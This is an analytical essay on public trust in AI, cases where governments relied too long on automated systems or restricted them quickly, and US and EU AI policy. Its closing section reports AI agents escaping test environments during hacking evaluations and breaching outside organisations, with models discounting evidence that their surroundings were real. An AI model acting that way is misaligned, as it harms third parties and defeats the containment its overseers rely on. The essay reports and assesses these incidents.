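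Other polls from the same weeks suggest different trends. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes growing worry in its headline and reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, but if the panel's bias is constant, it could still detect a real change. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in October, almost the same as the 63% who told Pew in February that AI was advancing too quickly. The comparison is rough because the two organisations asked different questions, but it would probably still have shown a big change in opinion.

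The larger rise in Quinnipiac's series, from 44% to 55%, came before the incidents. Over the same period, the share who gave no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good fell by only 4 points. Much of the rise may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion.

Annenberg's surveys are better suited to measuring short-term change, because mostly the same people answered them. Of the 1,320 adults who answered in June and July 2026, 1,241 had also answered in February and March. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%.

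A rise of 12 points in four months shows that opinion on an AI-related issue can change quickly, but it is weak evidence that trust in AI systems is falling. When Quinnipiac gave opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. People can have all of these objections and still trust AI systems.

Individual views in the Annenberg data also changed more than the averages suggest. The correlation between people's answers in the two surveys about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, whereas it would have been 1 if everyone had kept the same view. Some of the change probably comes from careless or undecided answers, but some people must have become more hopeful while others became less so. Changes in opposite directions largely cancel out, as they do with Chung and Yang's oscillators.

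### Switzerland and the Netherlands

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies of attitudes to AI that asked the same questions before and after ChatGPT appeared. It surveyed 1,514 adults in Switzerland in January and February 2022 and 1,488 others in July and August 2023. Both were quota samples, which match the population on characteristics such as age, gender and language but are not randomly selected.

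Respondents considered seven decisions that an AI system might make: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing an illness, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. Across all seven, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. Respondents also chose the best way to make each decision.

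| Who should decide | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human who checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Baumann and colleagues describe this as a growing demand for human oversight. But the last three rows add up to 90% in 2022 and 92% in 2023, so nearly everyone already wanted a human involved in 2022, and that share barely grew. The increase was in the share of people who wanted AI kept out of the decision altogether. If a government responded by requiring human reviewers, it would not satisfy the people whose views had changed.

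University graduates' acceptance of AI stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven scenarios, while men's fell significantly only in the one about loans. Baumann and colleagues suggest that news stories about chatbots' mistakes contributed to the decline, since the share of Swiss news that mentioned AI tripled, but they did not test this.

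In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tested the influence of news, aiming to detect a moral panic in its early stages. They surveyed a panel of Dutch adults about ChatGPT four times between January and October 2023. After quality checks, they had 1,212 usable respondents in the first survey and 750 in the last. They also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from 11 news organisations and used a language model to classify each sentence that mentioned it as negative, neutral or positive.

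Awareness spread quickly, from 56% of respondents to 88%. The number of news articles rose at first but then declined, and their overall tone did not change, contrary to the expectation that coverage would grow and become more negative and that the public would follow. The proportion of negative sentences fell slightly, while the proportion of neutral ones rose.

The public did not become steadily more alarmed. Respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rated how it would affect society on a scale from 1 (make it worse) to 7 (make it better).

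| 2023 survey | Average rating |
|---|---|
| January–February | 3.58 |
| March–April | 3.32 |
| July–August | 3.54 |
| September–October | 3.59 |

The dip in spring could be a very small swing. It came at about the time thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. But it could also reflect who was answering, because the share who had heard of ChatGPT, and so could give a rating, rose from 56% to 73% between the first two surveys. A model that accounted for each person's previous answer showed a slight trend towards more positive views, and showed that people came to expect a slightly smaller influence on society.

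To estimate each person's exposure to news, Dubèl and colleagues multiplied how often the person used each outlet by the number and tone of its ChatGPT articles in the four weeks before each survey. Exposure helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the statistical model predicted that 54% of people with high exposure would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of people with low exposure. The tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse.

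This counts against the idea that people simply absorb the alarm in the news they read. The test was rough, because the researchers knew which outlets people usually used but not which articles they read, and did not analyse television or social media coverage. They acknowledge that they can't say how news affects people during a moral panic, since they didn't find one. They suggest that societies may have learned to respond more calmly to new technology, or that a panic could still come once more children use chatbots.

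The Swiss and Dutch results may differ because the surveys started at different times. If opinion worsened in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Swiss study would have captured the fall, and the Dutch study would have started after much of it had happened. Pew's jump between 2022 and 2023 fits this explanation. So does the first Dutch average, which was already below the midpoint of 4, although there is no earlier Dutch figure to compare it with.

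The questions were also very different. A person can think that ChatGPT is harmless and still object to software that decides when a prisoner goes free. A third Swiss survey could help distinguish between these explanations. If acceptance stopped falling after 2023, the starting date would probably explain much of the difference. If it kept falling while views of chatbots stayed level, the questions would be the more likely cause.

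Neither study is a good guide to opinion in Asia, Africa or Latin America. Baumann and colleagues cite earlier research showing that acceptance of AI varies widely between countries and cultures.

### A panic that was supposed to pass

In May 2023, while the Dutch surveys were under way, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. In it, Grady and Castro placed generative AI in a stage they called "Rising Panic", "not yet at the height of hysteria". They predicted that public fear would peak and then decline as people became familiar with the technology, as they said fear of novels, recorded music and film had. They advised policymakers to hold off on any new rules aimed directly at generative AI until the hysteria had passed.

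In Pew's surveys, concern about AI held steady at 52% in both 2023 and 2026, while the share of Americans who use ChatGPT rose from 18% to 44%. Young adults, who use chatbots more than older people do, became more worried. Panics are supposed to be short-lived, so three years of steady concern is evidence against calling it a panic, though it doesn't show that the concern is justified.

Evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with AI reassures people. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month. This could mean that use reassures people, or that people who dislike AI avoid it. But in Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

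Grady and Castro could reply that they gave no timetable. In their own history, alarm over novels was already strong in 1817 and did not fade until the early twentieth century. They were also writing about alarm among journalists, campaigners and politicians, which a poll of the public doesn't measure. But if a panic can last for decades, predicting that it will pass is little help to a legislature deciding how long to wait. By Pew's measure, public concern has not subsided since they gave their advice in 2023.

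### More use, little trust

The public has used AI more without trusting it more, much like the programmers in Stack Overflow's surveys, whose use of AI grew while their trust in it fell. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed the question between the two surveys, which may account for some of the increase. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in less than a year, while the share who thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21%.

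Annenberg's figures are an exception to the rise in AI use. Between its two surveys in 2026, the share of people who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. The second survey took place in summer, when many students had no coursework, but daily use also fell among people over 65. A decline over four months is too short to overturn the longer trend, but it is a reason not to assume that use always rises.

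These polls did not measure whether people check what AI tells them, but one Quinnipiac question shows what checking they want for important decisions. If an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% would still want both to read theirs, 14% only the human and 3% only the AI. A Quinnipiac computer scientist interpreted this as distrust. It could equally be a sensible wish for a second opinion, although the experiments on automation bias suggest that a human reader may not catch the AI's errors.

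### Companies and regulators

Most Americans don't have much trust in AI companies or their leaders. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. In both 2024 and 2026, Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

Support for regulation is high and has changed slowly. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In Annenberg's surveys, the share who say it has done too little rose from 65% to 68%, which could be chance. In September 2026, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated,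 and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

These averages therefore offer little sign that the public demanded any abrupt shifts in American AI policy. This broad support could still weaken once a particular law is in force, because people may give much less thought to a policy when a pollster asks about it than when they start to feel its drawbacks.

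Many Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI properly. A Fox News poll found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in its ability to do so, a figure that has changed little since 2023. In a CBS News poll, most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately, while Republicans were divided.

Here too the parties have moved in opposite directions. Gottfried and colleagues give the share of each party with little or no confidence:

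| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The most likely explanation for the first row is that a Republican president replaced a Democratic one in January 2025. Two months later, according to Anderson and Bishop, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the United States to do so. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States.

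If trust in a regulator depends on who is president, a regulator that has changed nothing can lose the confidence of millions of people and gain that of millions of others at the same time. Pew can test this explanation after the presidency next changes party. If it is right, Democrats' confidence in the government as a regulator of AI should recover within a year or two and Republicans' should fall, even if the rules and the people who enforce them stay the same.

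## Cases of organisations that trusted an automated system too long or restricted one quickly

Inquiries, court cases and regulators' orders can show what an organisation did about a particular system and how long it took, which opinion polls can't. In Australia and the Netherlands, governments relied on automated checks of benefit claims for years after their own staff had warned against them. Other authorities have restricted an algorithm or an AI product within days or weeks of a failure. A reasonable decision can still turn out badly, so the fair way to judge these cases is by what the people in charge knew at the time or could easily have found out.

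### Robodebt

Under the scheme known as "Robodebt", Australia's Department of Human Services used a computer system to look for overpaid benefits. By law, a person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight. The department had records of what people had declared each fortnight, while the tax office had records of what employers had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. The system spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and treated any excess over the declared income as earnings the person had failed to declare.

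Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and truthfully declared no income for the 13 fortnights in which she then received benefits. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Unless she could prove otherwise, the department would demand repayment and could add a 10% penalty.

This is simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. The bigger change was in oversight. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, asking employers for details when necessary. The new scheme covered 866,857 cases from its first three tax years and aimed to involve staff as little as possible, according to a later royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The government expected the package of measures that included the scheme to save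 A$1.7 billion over five years.

People warned about the scheme before it started. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* dates the first legal advice to November 2014, and the royal commission's overview describes most of the other warnings.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | The Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, receives advice that averaging does not accord with the law | Human Services leaves averaging out of the proposal it prepares for Cabinet |
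| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of people make contact after receiving a letter | Human Services expands the scheme without a proper evaluation |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists and a national welfare council describe wrong debts | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates | Officials give a false account, and in April the Ombudsman reports that the scheme's rules reflect the law |
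| While the scheme runs | Tribunal members cancel debts because averaging alone can't prove them | Human Services corrects those cases and keeps averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice rejects averaging | Nobody has the advice finalised or acts on it |
| March to September 2019 | Government lawyers, and then the Solicitor-General, advise that averaging alone cannot establish a debt | In November the government stops raising debts on that basis |

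Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains part of this. It found that a manager at Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. The contributing causes it lists include the compliance staff's "profound ignorance" of social security law, a rushed timetable, and pressure from a superior to deliver. The ministers who approved the scheme had little chance of noticing, because it was one of 51 proposals from a single portfolio and they relied on departments to have checked each one. The commission also found that another official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and it cleared four other people, including the minister at the time, of corrupt conduct.

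Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's report against journalists, academics and a Senate committee. The Ombudsman had been deceived, but had also seen the 2014 advice and accepted Social Services' weak explanation of why it no longer applied. Social Services said Human Services had since given people a chance to correct the tax data, but that had been part of the plan from the start.

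The tribunal did not publish its decisions, so one person's win did little to help others with the same problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing decisions that involve significant points of law, and asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

The robodebt scheme ran from pilots in 2015 until November 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. It later paid about A$112 million in compensation, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Refunds and compensation total about A$1.3 billion, before legal costs. RNZ (2025) reports that the inquiry into the scheme found it had also caused several suicides.

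The 2014 legal advice cautiously raised a concern that averaging might not be consistent with the law, so officials could reasonably have sought a firmer opinion before going ahead. That uncertainty was no longer an excuse by 27 January 2017. The system had by then used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed, and the press was reporting many of its demonstrable errors. The royal commission says the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point.

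Robodebt was clearly a case of overreliance, but it is less clear that trust in the computer caused it. Automation bias can't explain why officials hid the income averaging from Cabinet. They had savings to deliver, and the scheme was useful to them whether or not they believed its results.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authorities work out later what they were entitled to. In 2013 the authorities introduced a "risk classification model", an algorithm that scored applications for the chance of error or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the model learned from experience and gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials saw a score but not the reasons for it. They suspended the benefits of parents the model selected and demanded more evidence, often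 without saying what was missing.

The model selected people for investigation, but much of the damage came afterwards, when a missing signature or a late payment could oblige a family to repay everything it had received. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) dates the wrongful accusations to between 2004 and 2019, so they began well before the algorithm. Marriages broke up, people lost their homes, and social workers removed over 1,600 children from affected families. Amnesty describes the model as a small part of the scandal, so the total harm is much greater than the harm caused by overreliance on the algorithm alone.

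Officials knew about the harm years before the policy changed. In Dutch News' *Renske Leijten* (2020), an opposition MP who campaigned for the parents says that ordinary civil servants had seen the consequences but nobody heeded their warnings. One official, Sandra Palmen, urged ministers in 2017 to compensate all the victims, but they ignored her. Dutch News' *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024) reports that she later became the junior minister responsible for compensation. According to Dutch News (2020), a parliamentary report in December 2020 found that Eric Wiebes, a former junior finance minister, had known that the approach had disproportionate consequences for parents.

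A Dutch House of Representatives inquiry examined why so many people had ignored the problem. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), partly blames financial pressure. Agencies facing budget cuts had to justify anti-fraud work by the money it recovered, which gave them a reason to look for fraud "even where none existed". The report also blames MPs and journalists who pushed for harsher treatment of fraud, and administrative courts that knew how devastating the results were but did not protect people.

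Fear of benefit fraud therefore helped to keep the Dutch system in place, and something similar happened in Australia. The royal commission heard evidence that welfare fraud there was tiny, although ministers had for years spoken as if it were common. Theories of moral panic describe how alarm leads to more control, and in both countries alarm about claimants led to more control of them but less scrutiny of the systems used to accuse them.

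The Dutch government may then have made the opposite mistake. In 2020 it decided to compensate victims, expecting several thousand, and eventually paid 44,000 people. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises reporting by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. The government had counted parents as victims if it had stopped their benefits without first sending them a letter. Officials warned that records of many such letters existed, but junior ministers blocked the use of those records. NRC's sources say that politicians and senior officials feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again.

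Twenty thousand mistaken payments of at least €30,000 each would total at least €600 million. *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), by the country's court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer, gives the estimated cost of the whole compensation programme as €11.6 billion. NRC relied on seven sources and internal documents, and the finance ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. But government auditors had confirmed earlier in 2026 that the letter records were accurate. If NRC is right, the authorities went from disbelieving parents without good evidence to believing them without checking, and both approaches led to worse decisions.

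### England's exam grades

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of Covid-19. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used an algorithm to keep grades in line with earlier years. For larger classes, the algorithm did not use the teachers' estimates. It predicted a spread of grades from the school's recent results, adjusted this for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the grades in the teachers' rank order. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade had little chance of getting one. Very small classes kept their teachers' estimates, which favoured private schools because they had more such classes.

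Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. About 39% of the algorithm's grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Pupils protested, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual gave each pupil whichever was higher, the teacher's estimate or the algorithm's grade.

Those four days produced little new information about the algorithm. The authorities had had most of the evidence for weeks before results day. A parliamentary committee had questioned the algorithm's fairness in July, and Ofqual's own test on 2019 data had found that it gave the right grade only about 60% of the time. Scotland had dropped a similar system two days before England's results came out. The change on results day was that hundreds of thousands of pupils could compare the two grades and complain at the same time.

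Ofqual also knew that teachers' estimates were generous. About 25% of A-level grades were A or A* in 2019, compared with about 28% under the algorithm and about 38% after it was dropped. Dropping the algorithm replaced unfairness between pupils in the same year with unfairness between pupils in different years. People who accept these figures can still disagree about which is worse.

The decision on 17 August was defensible because universities were already filling their places, and no appeals process could have corrected so many individual grades in time. The authorities made a more serious mistake by waiting, because in July they could still have told universities to expect uncertain grades or built a workable appeals process.

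### Two blocks on ChatGPT

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in early January 2023, about five weeks after its release. The department cited possible harm to learning and concerns about safety and accuracy. No one had yet measured how the chatbot affected schoolchildren. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy and wrote that fear had led the city to overlook the technology's potential.

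Later research partly supports the original worry. In a randomised trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on a later exam taken without it than students who had practised alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. New York had good reason to be careful, but its block was a weak remedy because pupils could still use ChatGPT for homework at home. The block also kept teachers from trying better ways of using it in class.

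On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. Besides the leak, it objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. In April the authority listed the changes it wanted, and the service returned on 28 April after OpenAI had made several of them, including an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

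Both blocks ended within months, but only New York's reversal was an admission of error. Italy's authority had set conditions, and it lifted the block once OpenAI had gone far enough towards meeting them. A regulator that restores access because a product has changed may have had the right level of trust in it throughout.

The Italian decision can still be criticised as disproportionate. Data protection authorities elsewhere in the European Union had the same law and much the same evidence, but investigated without blocking the service. The €15 million fine that the Italian authority imposed on OpenAI in December 2024 doesn't settle whether the block was proportionate, because the same authority had ordered the block and OpenAI contested the fine.

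The block's effect on work seems to have been small. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and first reported that output in Italy fell by about half for two working days before recovering. In a later analysis with more users, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. On that evidence, a month without ChatGPT in early 2023 was a modest sacrifice for finding out how it handled personal data. The same block would disrupt far more work now that many people use AI every day.

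### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown it video of the collision but not of the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video.

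The human driver caused the first impact, and one unusual crash is weak evidence of how often a fleet will injure people. But the regulator had learned that the software in every Cruise car could carry out a dangerous manoeuvre with a person underneath. It also had reason to think it could not rely on what Cruise told it. If a company's reports are unreliable, its good safety statistics are weaker evidence too, so the reporting problem justified a broader restriction than the crash alone would have.

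Later evidence supports what the DMV concluded in October 2023. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to play the full video to officials over a poor internet connection and then failed to mention the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service the following month.

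### Waymo and the 82% figure

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a section of Route 101 that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways.

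*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the California DMV banned Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety." The DMV pointed out that the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Route 101 site had involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in other states. The ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

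The ban seems to conflict with Waymo's safety record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If the same were true on freeways, the ban would make people less safe.

But an average over all roads can hide a poor record on one kind. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, and by the time of the ban offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Suppose that 5% of its miles were on freeways, and that people have injury crashes at the same rate on freeways as elsewhere. Waymo's overall rate could be 18% of the human rate even if its cars crashed twice as often as people on freeways, provided they crashed only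 8.4% as often on other roads:

0.95 × 8.4% + 0.05 × 200% ≈ 18%

These inputs are invented, and Waymo's freeway record may be excellent. A regulator would need the freeway figures to know.

The average is also not much use for judging the risk of rare disasters, such as a car driving into a work zone at freeway speed, which could kill several workers at once. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash for every 100 million miles, so at that rate 270 million miles would bring only about three. That is too few to show whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths as well as they prevent injuries.

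A failure should count more against a good record if it has happened before. One wrong turn into a closed lane barely changes a record of millions of miles. If it happens again after the company has tried to fix it, regulators learn that the fix did not work and that the company may not fully understand the problem. Shared software makes a repeated failure more serious. Three human drivers who enter a closed lane may have made unrelated mistakes, but three Waymos probably made the same one because they run the same software, and the rest of the fleet could soon repeat it.

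It would be most useful to know how often Waymo's cars drive into the construction zones they encounter, and how often human drivers make the same mistake. The DMV's published reasons include neither rate. Its decision was still reasonable given what it knew, because it restricted the cars on freeways, where the failure kept recurring, and left them on city streets, where most of the favourable evidence comes from. A ban from all roads would have been much harder to justify, as would keeping the freeway ban after Waymo had shown in tests that its cars recognised closures reliably.

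### The decisions compared

For the two benefits systems, the table shows how long authorities took to change course after a clear internal warning. For the others, it shows the time from the triggering event to the restriction.

| Case | Trigger | Time to decision | What was known then | Reversed? | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Court challenges and the Solicitor-General's advice | 5 years | Averaging probably broke the law, and by 2017 it had clearly produced wrong debts | No | Supports stopping years earlier |
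| Dutch childcare benefits | Public exposure in 2018 | About 3 years from the 2017 advice to the decision to compensate | Small mistakes were ruining families | No, but compensation may have gone too far | Supports stopping years earlier |
| England's exam algorithm | Results day | 4 days | The algorithm was unfair to some pupils, and teachers' grades were generous | No | Top grades rose sharply, and the choice remains a matter of values |
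| New York's ChatGPT block | Release of ChatGPT | About 5 weeks | Very little | Yes, after about 4 months | Supports caution but not a network block |
| Italy's ChatGPT block | Data leak | 10 days | A leak, no age check and poor information for users | Yes, after 4 weeks, when OpenAI had made changes | Small, mixed effects on programmers |
| Cruise suspension | Crash and dragging | 22 days | A dangerous manoeuvre and doubts about the company's honesty | No, and the service closed | Supports the suspension |
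| Waymo freeway ban | Three cars in a construction closure | 6 days | Repeated failures after fixes, and a strong overall record | Not by mid-November 2026 | Too early to tell |

Fast restrictions were not usually panics. Of the five, only New York's block was based on almost no evidence, and it is the only one that the institution responsible later called a mistake. The DMV acted quickly against Cruise and Waymo, but it gave a specific, checkable reason each time.

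### Does overreliance last years while restriction takes days?

The choice of starting date explains part of the difference in the table between organisations that took years to stop relying on a bad system and those that restricted one within days or weeks. Australia's government changed course on Robodebt about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice, so the case would count as a fairly fast restriction if timed from that advice. In San Francisco, fire officials had complained for months about Cruise's cars blocking emergency crews, and in August 2023 the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet. Measured from those complaints, the suspension took much longer than 22 days.

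It is fairer to compare how long each mistake lasted after somebody pointed it out. The two benefits systems still stand out by that measure. Robodebt continued for almost three years after the press exposed it, while New York corrected its block within about four months.

Money probably explains some of this. The benefits agencies expected to gain from every debt they raised and would have to pay people back if they admitted a mistake. New York lost no money by unblocking a website. How visible the errors were also mattered. England's pupils all received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' estimates. Robodebt's victims received separate letters that didn't explain the calculation, and many at first assumed the error was theirs.

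New York quickly reversed its ChatGPT ban, but this is only weak evidence against the earlier prediction that mistaken bans should last longer than mistaken purchases. The ban did little to stop teachers and pupils from learning what ChatGPT did well, because they could use it at home.

### Why famous cases are a biased sample

All of these cases are well known, which makes them poor evidence of how long such mistakes usually last. Suppose 100 agencies adopt faulty systems. Ninety of them notice within three months, and ten take five years. The average delay is about nine months:

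(90 × 0.25 + 10 × 5) / 100 = 0.725 years

If ten organisations take five years to correct a faulty automated system and others take three months, inquiries and newspapers will mostly cover the ten, because three months of mistakes rarely cause a scandal. Anyone who studied only the famous cases would conclude that correction takes five years. Britain's Post Office is famous because it trusted its faulty Horizon accounting software for many years.

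The restrictions people remember are likely to be faster and more dramatic than the typical one, because a sudden ban on a popular product makes news at once. A hospital that quietly declines to renew a useful tool does not make news, and neither does an official who considers a ban, looks at the evidence and decides against it.

Some automated systems escape attention for years. Sweden's social insurance agency introduced a machine-learning model to detect benefit fraud in 2013. According to Computer Weekly, journalists reported eleven years later, in November 2024, that it disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and those without degrees, and was largely ineffective at finding fraud by men and rich people. Other agencies may be using systems with similar faults that no journalist has examined, so the known cases probably understate the total,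 even though they last longer than average.

Public registers of government algorithms, which Amnesty recommended after the Dutch scandal, would allow a better test. Researchers could draw a random sample of systems, including those that worked well and those that agencies quietly dropped. For each system, they would record the dates of the first credible warning, any restriction and any reversal. They would then ask independent experts to judge each decision using only the documents available on the day it was made. The experts should not know how the case ended, because people who know that a system failed tend to think the failure was obvious from the start.

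## National AI policy in the United States and the European Union, 2023 to 2026

A government can require tests and disclosures for whole classes of AI systems, so one policy change can affect oversight more than hundreds of decisions about single products. Between October 2023 and December 2026, the United States imposed reporting requirements on AI developers, cancelled those requirements, and then asked the largest companies for voluntary audits. The European Union (EU) passed a binding law, came under pressure to delay it, and began to enforce part of it. In Pew's surveys, Americans' concern about AI hardly changed in those years.

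### Federal policy from Biden to Trump

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to report the results of its safety tests. Few if any models had been trained with that much computation. The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The order came eleven months after ChatGPT's release. There had been no AI disaster, and officials were mostly preparing for harms that had not yet happened.

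President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as his party's platform had promised. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI. In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name. In July the White House published a plan for winning the AI race that relied on lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres.

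In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. President Trump returned to the idea of blocking such laws in December, when he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

The revocation does not look like a response to evidence about AI, because nobody had shown by January 2025 that large models had become safer or that the companies' reports were useless. It could still have been defensible for other reasons, such as if the reports cost more than they were worth.

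### A European law under pressure

The EU's AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024, after the European Parliament and national governments approved it that spring. Its requirements apply in stages. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had to follow transparency rules since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

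In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the European Commission to pause parts of the EU's AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. But that November the Commission proposed postponing the rules on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. It noted that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The companies had made the same argument, so it is unclear how much of the change came from lobbying.

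The date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models did not change. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales.

### Break-ins during tests

AI companies test how well their agents can hack, usually in a closed environment with imitation targets. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped such an environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had attacked three outside organisations, and it had disclosed a fourth incident by early September. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

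Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, in the company's own cases, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. Anthropic judged this reckless but found no attempt at concealment.

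These incidents show that several of the best-resourced companies in the field wrongly believed their test environments were closed. A regulator who had relied on their word had good reason to check more. The incidents are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the testers had asked the models to hack something.

On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the break-ins, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The reporting duty that Trump revoked might have alerted the government to such warnings, but this is speculation because the duty covered test results, not employees' complaints.

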